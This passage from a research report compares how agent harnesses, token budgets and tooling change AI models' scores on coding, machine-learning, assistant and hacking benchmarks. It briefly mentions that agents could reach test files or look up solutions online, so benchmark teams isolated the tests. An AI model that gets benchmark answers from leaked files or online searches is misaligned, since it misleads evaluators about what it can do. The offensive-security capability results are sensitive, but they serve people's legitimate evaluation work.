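Version 3.0 made the test hard again, with 74 new tasks on which the best models scored about 34%. The Terminal-Bench team also moved the tests into a separate container that the agent cannot reach, and told agents not to search for solutions online, which it found surprisingly effective. For version 4.0, the team reset the limits on time, processing power and memory. It first ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Outsiders can therefore no longer gain much by managing time better, as LangChain had.

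The best models score far below 100% on these versions, which left specialists plenty of room to improve, but few have appeared. The results the team published with version 3.0 use Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, a third-party coding tool. Cursor ran only xAI's Grok 4.5, and no other harness ran that model for comparison. In the lower half of the version 4.0 board, Snorkel AI lists harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, along with mini-SWE-agent, which ran two of Google's Flash models.

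An outside entry, Copilot Fusion, has since taken first place. Snorkel AI lists it at 71.2% on version 4.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each. Copilot is the coding agent of GitHub, the code-hosting company, which also compares it directly with the model makers' harnesses, using the same model, task, context size and reasoning effort. The name "Fusion" suggests that it combines models. If so, the 5.4-point lead isn't an outside gain for any one model, but it would still mean that outsiders had built a better agent from released models than the developers had.

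### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

The harness at the top of the old version 2.0 board, NexAU-AHE, apparently takes its name from Agentic Harness Engineering, a method that automates what LangChain did. A model reads the records of failed runs, rewrites the harness, tests the new version and repeats. Meta-Harness, the best of the other outsiders with Opus 4.6, works in a similar way. Wang and colleagues call this harness evolution and argue that earlier studies left out an obvious control for the number of tries. A method that tries each task many times while it improves the harness might score higher just because of the extra tries.

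They ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on version 2.1, starting from the harness with one command-line tool, and allowed every method five attempts per task. The simplest method made five separate attempts and picked one. Another gave each new attempt a summary of the previous one. AHE rewrote one harness for all tasks, and a fourth method rewrote the harness separately for each task. The table shows averages over the three models.

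| Method | Score without access to the tests | Tasks solved at least once, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without the tests, the model had to judge its own work. Evolving one harness for all tasks then gave a slightly lower score than doing nothing, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than five points. Rewriting the harness for each task did better. It was the best method for Opus 4.6, at 76.0% against 74.7% for five separate attempts, but the separate attempts scored higher on average.

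In the other setting, the methods were told whether each attempt had passed the real tests. Users don't have that information, so the high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence of how well the methods would work in practice. The scores can still be used to compare methods, and the evolved harness solved fewer tasks over its five rounds than the unchanged harness did in five tries. Although the number of attempts was matched, the evolving methods also used extra tokens to analyse records and rewrite code.

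Wang and colleagues then looked for gains that carry over to new tasks. They let AHE work on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as LangChain's.

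This is evidence against automatic evolution as an explanation of outside gains, and it makes the scores of NexAU-AHE and Meta-Harness look less impressive. It is weaker evidence about Dirac or Capy, whose harnesses people designed. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of AHE that fetches existing harnesses from the internet, because it could bring in software others had already tuned to this benchmark, and they allowed only five rounds.

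Wang and colleagues suggest that the result was flat because a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that a model can solve, and the few remaining failures may come from the model itself. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. The same kind of method produced clear gains on unfamiliar games, where neither explanation applies.

### Similar success, very different token counts

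*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared third-party harnesses with each other. Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. They used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark released by Alibaba, and gave the models one attempt per task, nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit.

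With Qwen, Goose solved 48% of the tasks and the other two harnesses solved 50%. With MiniMax, Goose solved 38% and the others 46%. Only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. The number of steps was similar, so the difference came from how much text each harness recorded per step.

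The 40-fold figure may be too high. It implies that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. The instructions sent to the model at every step would probably take more than 750 tokens alone. Goose reports a single total that doesn't separate input from output, and it may leave out text that OpenCode counts. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it compares totals, though they list differences in token accounting among the possible causes.

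With both models, the harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong answer, and OpenCode ran out of time. On the eight tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands solved 69%, while Goose and OpenCode each solved 38%, though eight tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

Liu and Han point out that one run per harness can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, with the internet cut off, and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models.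 Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, led by 2 points with Claude Opus 5.5.

Some models were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with a small Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Other studies have found larger differences. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses with eight models on 106 office, data and programming tasks. Its score multiplies success on the task by a language model's rating of how well the agent worked, and drops to zero if the agent breaks a security rule, so the 23.8-point range between harnesses that Liu and Han report is not a difference in success rates.

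Liu and Han also cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who runs another company's harness can make this kind of mistake, and it could affect the developers' products on Terminal-Bench as easily as an outsider's. Claude Code's score rose 12 points after the benchmark's tasks were repaired, with no change of model.

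## Machine-learning engineering and general assistant tasks: two controlled studies that disagree

Scores on leaderboards such as Terminal-Bench depend on the harness, but also on time limits, tuning and occasionally looked-up answers. Two studies from 2026 removed much of this by changing the harness while holding the model and tasks fixed. One, on machine-learning engineering, found that a plain coding agent did as well as anything more elaborate. The other, on questions for a general assistant, found that the harness could change Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and that stronger models did not depend on it less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of the 28-point difference is between harnesses that also had different tools.

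### From chat to a coding agent

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a paper from Apple and the Swiss technical university EPFL, studied machine-learning engineering, the work of building systems that learn to predict something from data. Its main test was MLE-bench, which turns 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle into tasks for agents. The agent gets the data and a description, and submits predictions. The grader ranks these against the original human entries, so a run can earn a medal. The study used 30 of the tasks, almost the same 30 on which OpenAI reported GPT-5's results.

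Every run used the same hardware, including one graphics processor, and the longest lasted 24 hours. Most used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.AI. Brilliantov and colleagues wrote simple versions of the usual kinds of harness in one codebase, so that moving from one harness to the next changed as little else as possible.

In the simplest setup, a chat, the model got the task and an overview of the data and replied with a complete program. The harness ran the program and, if it crashed, sent back the error and asked for a corrected version. In the next setup, the model worked in a coding-agent session built on OpenCode, where it could open files, run commands and debug its own work. Both setups had six hours. Moving from chat to the agent session gave by far the largest gain in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, improved greatly, and even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller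 Google model, did better.

Many published harnesses add a search on top of this, in which the agent produces many solutions and follows a rule for choosing which one to work on next. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four rules over 24 hours. One always continued from the latest solution, another from the best, a third balanced the best against less explored ones, and the fourth started from scratch each time. Under each rule, the agents beat between 64% and 67% of the human entries on average. The widest gap between rules was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

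They then dropped the search rules and let one session run for the whole 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever the model stopped early. This set-up, which they call Malena, earned a medal on 59.4% of the tasks. That was 7 to 12 points more than the four search rules, and each lead was larger than chance would explain. Removing the rules produced the second-largest gain on the ladder.

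Adding more agents did not help. On 14 tasks of medium difficulty, Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of runs. The rate was 45.2% when Malena was encouraged to delegate to subagents and 52.4% when three copies worked in parallel. It fell to 33.3% when the three copies could also message each other, and only this drop was clearly more than noise. The copies shared one graphics processor, so competition for hardware may explain part of the drop.

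The pattern probably arises because a chat model writes its program without being able to inspect the data or try anything out, so the harness has to do that work. A model with a command line can run an experiment, see the score and decide what to try next, which is already a search. In one task, recognising individual whales from photographs of their tails, Malena settled on a two-stage method within the first 17 of its 80 recorded steps and spent the rest of the run improving the parts of that method.

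Small design choices in the harness can still matter, sometimes more than an elaborate search. Malena includes a status tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware. Removing it along with the tools for background jobs lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, while removing only the job tools made no clear difference. So the status tool added around ten points. Automatic reminders of the time, which LangChain had found useful under Terminal-Bench's short limits, lowered the rate to 48.9%.

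The agents also often found a better solution than the one they submitted. If we count the best solution each run found, starting from scratch each time did about as well as Malena. But the agents chose their final entry by their own score estimates, which weren't comparable because each attempt used a different sample of the data. Poor choices lowered the from-scratch results by 6.8 percentile points, compared with 1.9 for Malena. A harness that chose better could recover some of this loss.

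### Malena against four published harnesses

A simplified search might do worse than the original, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four open-source harnesses as released, apart from necessary fixes. MLEvolve keeps a tree of candidate programs and asks the model for each new one in a separate call. Arbor's coordinator maintains a tree of ideas and sends them to other agents to test. AiScientist runs as one long conversation, keeps notes in files and can call subagents. ScienceFlow runs workers in parallel. The table shows the share of runs that won a medal, averaged over all 30 tasks, with 24 hours per run.

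| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | not run |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat all four other harnesses by margins too large to be due to chance. With the other two strong models, several harnesses did about as well as Malena, and none was reliably better. Arbor scored higher with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but not reliably so.

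Gemma was the exception. With it, MLEvolve's entries beat 42.9% of the human competitors on average, compared with 32.4% for Malena's. That difference is statistically reliable, though the difference in medals is not. A weaker model seems to benefit from a harness that sets its next step. Gemma also has a smaller context window than GLM 5.2, which could hurt it in a day-long session. When Brilliantov and colleagues shrank GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000, its medal rate on ten tasks fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a drop within the noise.

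Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. They did fix faults that stopped two of the rivals from making tool calls with GLM 5.2. They also found that MLEvolve, running DeepSeek V4 Flash on a ten-task sample, won no medals at the highest reasoning effort. At medium effort it won them in 25% of runs, because shorter thinking let it try more than three times as many solutions. They used medium effort, but they could have missed other settings that held the rivals back.

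The runs had equal time but used different numbers of tokens. With GLM 5.2, the typical Malena run used about $12 of tokens and the typical AiScientist run about $2. Most of the difference comes from Malena's single session resending old text at every step. The two harnesses read and wrote similar amounts of new text. Renting the hardware for a day costs $24 to $85, more than the tokens for either typical run.

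Faulty tasks may have exaggerated the gain at the first step of the ladder. In four of the 30 tasks, the agent was given the wrong files, and in three of those four the files contained the answers. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired these tasks for the comparison with published harnesses, but they ran the earlier steps, from chat to the single session, on the unrepaired versions. An agent that can open any file could have found leaked answers that a chat model with only an overview would miss. Three tasks out of 29 could explain some of a very large gain, but not all of it.

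Kaggle solutions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena's code with 1,350 real solutions and found no sign of copying. They then ran NatureBench, a newer set of tasks in which the agent tries to beat the result published in a Nature-journal paper on that paper's own test. On 40 of these tasks, with eight hours each, GLM 5.2 beat the published result 21.7% of the time in Malena, 17.5% in AiScientist and 10.8% in MLEvolve. Kimi K3 did so 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7% of the time, respectively. The differences between Malena and AiScientist are within the margin of error. MLEvolve's low scores may partly reflect the rules, which let an agent check its score any number of times and count only the best one. MLEvolve checked a median of eight times per run, about half as often as the other two.

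### "Post-training ate the harness"

Brilliantov and colleagues use this slogan for their hypothesis about why elaborate harnesses have lost their advantage. If training has already built planning and error recovery into the model, a harness that supplies them again adds little.

Their evidence comes from DeepSeek V4, a family of open models released first as previews and later in final versions. The previews did about equally well in chat and in a coding-agent session. The final versions did clearly better in the session than in chat, though the gap was smaller than for GLM 5.2. Brilliantov and colleagues say that the two sets of models have comparable foundations and that the final ones received substantially more training as coding agents.

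This is suggestive, and they present it only as a hypothesis. They did not control the training, so anything else DeepSeek changed between the releases could have caused the difference. Also, in their list of models, the file with a date in its name is the final version for the larger model but the preview for the smaller one. Unless that is just a mistake in the list, one of the two comparisons is backwards.

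The larger problem is that the comparison shows only that more post-training made a basic harness more useful, since the final models gained more than the previews from having a command line. Testing whether post-training makes an elaborate harness less useful would require running both the preview and the final version in a plain session and in something like MLEvolve, then checking whether MLEvolve's advantage is smaller for the final version. The study ran only the final version of the smaller DeepSeek model in the published harnesses. The nearest substitute is the contrast between Gemma and the stronger models, but these differ in size, maker and context window as well as in training.

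Two training experiments with small models test the idea more directly. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that trains a model with 9 billion parameters and rewrites its harness during training. A second model writes advice on how to approach particular tasks, and a third revises the tools and the hooks, which are bits of code that run automatically at certain points. The method beat ordinary training by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers removed the parts one at a time, the gains persisted without the written advice, so the model had absorbed it. Removing the revised tools and hooks lowered the score by up to 7.7 points, so post-training had not replaced them.

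Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as putting a clean knife in a drawer. They trained small Qwen models in a bare harness and in richer ones that list the possible actions at each step. A rich harness helped more when it was present during training than when they added it afterwards. When they renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5, models trained in the bare harness did much worse, although they had done about as well as the others with the original tools.

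This supports the view that developers have an advantage over outsiders because they control the training. It also shows how unfamiliar tools can hide a model's ability. But the game's own simulator supplied the list of possible actions, which few real tasks provide, and the trained models were far smaller than those developers sell.

### Thirty-five releases of the same harness

If a better harness got much more out of a model, a fixed model's score should rise as its harness matures. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* using Qwen Code, a coding agent that began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI and supports the Qwen models. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

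The share of solved tasks did not rise significantly, and some early releases beat later ones, even though the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to solve somewhat more tasks (a correlation of 0.44) but cost more. Changes to the code that calls the model or manages its context were the most often associated with a drop in quality. In every example of a drop that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe, the new version had passed the project's own automatic tests, which check whether the software works, not how well the agent performs.

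With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error for a single release can reach 14 points either way, so the study can't rank one release against the next. A steady improvement over 35 releases would have been much easier to see. The result fits what Nadgir and colleagues found on CORE-Bench, where GPT-5.1 did worse in a newer version of Codex.

The study is weaker evidence of how much a harness *could* add. The people who maintain a coding product work mainly on features, safety and bugs, not benchmark scores. About 30% of the changes in the five harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed were bug fixes. A team that worked only on the score might have raised it. The study also covers only one harness, and SWE-bench Verified has the faults described earlier.

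### Three harnesses on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. GAIA is a set of 466 questions for a general assistant, which must search the web, read files and reason over several steps to reach a short answer. Starace, an independent researcher, used the questions with public answers at Level 1 (53 questions) and the harder Level 2 (86 questions). He registered his predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards.

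He compared three harnesses. ReAct is the plain loop that METR also uses. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy of the model writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third judges the answer and can send it back. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools. He ran Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on every question three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

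The table shows the share of correct answers at Level 2, excluding runs that one software fault spoiled. The last column, calculated from Starace's counts, compares only the two harnesses that plan first.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Best minus worst | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
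| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness, as one would expect if post-training had built in the good habits. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. A statistical test across both levels found that the harness's effect differed between models, but not in the direction he had predicted, so he rejected the hypothesis.

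His other predictions also had mixed results. He expected the harness with a rater to beat ReAct at Level 2, and it reliably did for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. He expected planning first to help most with questions that come with a document. It didn't, but only 16 questions come with one, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all of those at Level 2 correctly with ReAct.

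At Level 2, the plain loop took the longest and made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for Planner-then-Executor. Gemini in Planner-then-Executor was the most accurate combination at that level and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Testing Gemini only in ReAct would have cost more and produced a score 17 points lower.

### How much weight the 28 points can bear

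The ReAct baseline had different tools from the other two harnesses. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but he ran ReAct as it came in a standard package, with a web browser that the agent has to steer from page to page. The other two had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search where available. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore reflect differences in both the tools and the loop, and that only the other two harnesses give a clean comparison of structure.

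On that clean comparison, the result for Opus shrinks to 1.3 points, the gap between the two planning harnesses. Both score more than 26 points above ReAct, so either planning of any kind or the search tool helps Opus a great deal. The study can't separate these explanations, but Anthropic trains Claude on web search, probably with a similar tool. If so, part of the 28-point gain comes from the developer's own tool.

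The rejected prediction also looks different in a comparison of the two planning harnesses. Haiku's score differs between them by about 25 points at both levels, while Sonnet's and Opus's differ by less than 4. Haiku's 26-point gap at Level 2 comes from a harness that hurt it, since it did worse in Planner-then-Executor than in ReAct. Gemini doesn't fit the pattern, because it is a leading model and still gained almost 11 points from one planning harness to the other. Its runs had no technical errors, but with 86 questions, part of that gain may be chance.

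A software fault makes the size of the gap uncertain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which caused 314 runs to fail, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. For Opus at Level 2, the fault ended 43 of 258 runs in one harness and 53 of 258 in the other, but none in ReAct. The gap for Opus is 14 points if these runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are excluded. The fault occurred when an agent requested a web page whose address the harness had already trimmed from the agent's context, which is more likely in long runs and so perhaps on harder questions. If so, 28 is too high, and the true figure is probably between the two.

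Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which he had planned to use, because pilot runs showed that its cost was hard to predict. This may be the study's most important weakness as evidence about what developers leave untested. A harness that makes the model write a plan gives it room to think before it acts, as extended reasoning does, so some of the gain from planning might vanish with reasoning switched on, a setting available to customers. Opus 4.7 is not at its best without reasoning, and a gain that only makes up for the missing setting is not evidence that the developer missed something.

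He worked alone, his budget ran out twice during the experiment, and no second team has checked the set-up, though he published his code, settings and logs so that others can. He planned a run on questions whose answers are secret but did not carry it out, so some of the high scores may come from answers that the models had memorised or that the agents had found through their web access.

### How far the two studies agree

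In both studies, the largest gains came when the model could do something new. On MLE-bench, the model went from writing a program without running anything to running commands. On GAIA, Opus improved when it got a search tool and an editor, along with a plan. When the tools stayed the same, rearranging the steps around a strong model usually changed little. The four search rules on MLE-bench differed by less than three percentile points, and Opus's two planning harnesses differed by about one point. The arrangement mattered a lot for the weak model in each study, Gemma in one and Haiku in the other.

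The remaining differences have several possible causes. Brilliantov and colleagues ran their models at the highest reasoning effort, except with MLEvolve, while Starace switched reasoning off. The agents in Brilliantov and colleagues' study could also test each solution on held-back data and improve it for up to a day. Agents answering GAIA questions had no such feedback, and a typical attempt took two or three minutes, so an agent that started badly had less chance to notice. Planner-Actor-Rater has its own check, but Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 did about as well or better in the harness without one, so such a check is probably not what helped them.

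The models differed too. Starace used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Brilliantov and colleagues used open ones. Repeating Starace's experiment with reasoning switched on and the same tools in every harness would test most of these explanations. Until someone does that, the GAIA result is good evidence that a poorly equipped harness can hide a strong model's abilities, but it only weakly supports the idea that arranging a harness cleverly reveals new ones.

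Neither study measures outside gain, because neither includes a developer's product. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 ran in OpenCode and in open-source research systems, not in software from Z.AI or Moonshot. The Claude models on GAIA ran in three generic loops, not in Claude Code or Anthropic's research set-up with memory and subagents. Neither study includes a specialist company's system either. The four published harnesses are specialised in machine-learning engineering, but the comparison limited them to one graphics processor and one day per task, and a company that sold such work could spend far more. OpenAI's harness for MLE-Bench Revised comes closer to such a system, but OpenAI has not published its scores.

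## Security testing: XBOW and GPT-5

XBOW is the kind of specialist company that both of those studies left out. It sells automated penetration tests, in which AI agents attack a website with the owner's permission and report the flaws they can prove. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described its hacking ability as about equal to that of o3, an earlier model. Eight days later, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled its agent's performance compared with the models it used before. Neither company published a test of GPT-5 in both harnesses, so it is unclear how much more XBOW's harness got out of the model than OpenAI's did.

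### What OpenAI and Pattern Labs found

OpenAI's first hacking test used more than 100 public challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. In these contests, participants break into a deliberately weak program or system to find a secret piece of text, the flag, which proves they succeeded. The challenges ranged from high-school to professional level. OpenAI gave each model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands, and allowed 16 attempts per challenge. GPT-5 did no better than earlier models. ChatGPT agent scored highest on the college-level challenges and o3 on the professional ones.

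In the second test, GPT-5 could not break into any of the five simulated networks unaided. When OpenAI gave the models a rough plan of attack, GPT-5 occasionally solved two of the easier networks, slightly more often than o3. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models were below its High threshold for hacking.

Pattern Labs, the outside firm that tested GPT-5 before release, found that the model solved several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on those that both could solve, and got further on some hard ones. Pattern Labs still judged that GPT-5 could not automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, so the firm's results did not contradict OpenAI's rating.

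OpenAI's scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI used pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, while Pattern Labs measured average success rates. Pass@12 can hide a gain in reliability. A model that solves a challenge on 20% of its attempts has a pass@12 of 93%, and one that solves it on half of its attempts scores almost 100%, so a 30-point improvement appears as seven points. Pass@12 makes sense for judging risk, since an attacker can keep trying, but it doesn't distinguish well between reliable and erratic models.

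### What XBOW reported

de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, compared GPT-5 with XBOW's best earlier set-up, a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. Both ran inside XBOW's own platform.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
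| Share of the other set-up's findings that one run also found | 23% | 70% |
| False alarms for one class of flaw | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated the previous week's live demonstration on real websites whose owners invite hackers to look for flaws through the platform HackerOne. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

"Doubling" describes the live test better than the benchmark, where the pass rate rose by a factor of 1.4, though failures fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. The third row suggests an even larger difference. If both shares describe the same overlap, GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws as the mix did, but de Moor and Ziegler don't give the counts needed to check this.

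The drop in steps is the weakest of these results. De Moor and Ziegler observed that GPT-5 packs long sequences of commands into one step, so 17 of its steps may contain as much work as 24 of another model's. For the same reason, XBOW later preferred to compare models by output tokens rather than steps.

### Why this is not an outside gain

In the notation B(model, harness) used for outside gain, XBOW measured

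B(GPT-5, XBOW) − B(Sonnet and Gemini mix, XBOW) = 79 − 55 = 24 points.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 scored about the same as o3. The outside gain would be how much higher GPT-5 scores when XBOW runs it than when OpenAI does, on the same tasks. Neither company published that figure, and it can't be worked out from their separate comparisons of GPT-5 with other models, because they used different tasks and different comparison models.

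De Moor and Ziegler credit their platform with unlocking "dormant" abilities in GPT-5. The platform has specialised tools suited to language models, agents for different classes of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. But the older models scored 55% on the same platform, so the platform alone cannot explain the 24-point gain. GPT-5 must be better at something the platform uses. De Moor and Ziegler agree, and conclude that GPT-5 has much more general security expertise than OpenAI's tests brought out. They also think it balances exploring with planning better than earlier reasoning models, one of which spent many minutes reasoning about a website before sending it a single request.

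The result still casts doubt on OpenAI's tests, which put GPT-5 level with o3, whereas two specialist firms found it clearly ahead of the models they compared it with. XBOW had got little out of o3, so the gap between o3 and GPT-5 on its platform may have been larger than 24 points. A test that misses a difference of that size can also fail to show that a model is nearing a risk threshold. The rating could still be right, because XBOW tested GPT-5 on finding flaws in websites, not on carrying out a complete attack on a defended network.

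XBOW had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the platform it praised. Its benchmark is private, and de Moor and Ziegler don't state how many cases it contained. Epoch AI later included an XBOW benchmark in its own index of hacking ability, but reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that it could not confirm further details with the company. A pass rate of 79% means that GPT-5 missed 21% of the cases, but in April 2026 XBOW put GPT-5's miss rate at 40%. XBOW had presumably moved to a harder benchmark, so its scores from the two years aren't comparable.

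XBOW could have run an inexpensive matched test of GPT-5 and o3, each in Codex and in XBOW's own platform, on the same vulnerable applications and with the same token budget. The four scores would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the platform, and shown whether GPT-5 benefits more from the platform than o3 does.

### GPT-5 in live competitions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, provided independent evidence. Its paper *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the model's results in three live capture-the-flag contests. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in one of the hardest events of the year, 49th of 474 in the second and 43rd of 518 in the third, beating about 90% or more of the teams each time. The organisers wrote the challenges for these events, so the model probably had not memorised the answers.

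Palisade used no specialist harness. The researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences, or used Codex. If a solution failed, they sent back the error message and the model fixed it. In the three cases they describe in detail, they used GPT-5 Pro, the setting for which OpenAI had not rerun its safety tests. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes to solve one of these challenges, which only 8% of the teams solved. The median time for those teams was almost six hours, but this was measured from when the challenge appeared, so it includes sleep and work on other problems.

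This suggests that much of GPT-5's ability was available to anyone with a subscription, and that OpenAI's own products were enough to show it. The results don't show that GPT-5 was better than o3, because Palisade did not enter o3. The rankings also make GPT-5 look somewhat stronger than it was, because the field included every team that solved at least one challenge, and GPT-5 solved ten in total across the three contests. Reworr and colleagues add that AI systems still needed scaffolding and human guidance to turn single exploits into a complete operation, which is consistent with OpenAI's rating.

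### Larger budgets on the same model

The same model can also score higher just by running longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) ran with very high limits on tokens or turns. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 20 times as many as it had given GPT-5 before release. Both automatically shortened the agent's history so that it could keep working.

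Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and models released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last. Still, an average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. That is trivial for a company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

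AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured the effect using time horizons like METR's, but for hacking tasks and an 80% chance of success. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so each doubling of the budget lengthened it by a little over half on average. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May 2026, but a recent model in the middle of the range shows a similar effect, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

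The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Older models often got stuck or lost track of what they had done, so extra tokens were wasted on them. This is a reason to expect more unused ability in newer models when testers keep an old token limit.

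*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that getting more out of an agent can take little engineering. The study raised budgets to between 5 and 30 million tokens, had the model summarise its earlier work when the context grew too long, and let it submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A second model ended the attempt if several answers in a row were equivalent. Repeated submission is fair in a hacking contest, where a flag is either right or wrong and an attacker could keep guessing too, but in a task with hidden tests it could give the model more tries than a real user would get.

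METR saw little benefit when it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens on software tasks, and AISI cites METR's findings as a reason for caution outside security. The two sets of results may be compatible, because AISI's gain of about 25% on software benchmarks came between 1 million and 10 million tokens, mostly below the range METR tested. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and they didn't help at all on a set of health questions. AISI also says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

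Larger budgets might therefore have changed OpenAI's results for GPT-5, but OpenAI did not publish how many tokens it allowed per attempt in its hacking tests. GPT-5 also tended to stop early, and raising the limit makes no difference when a model stops before reaching the existing one.

### Spending more on a cheaper model

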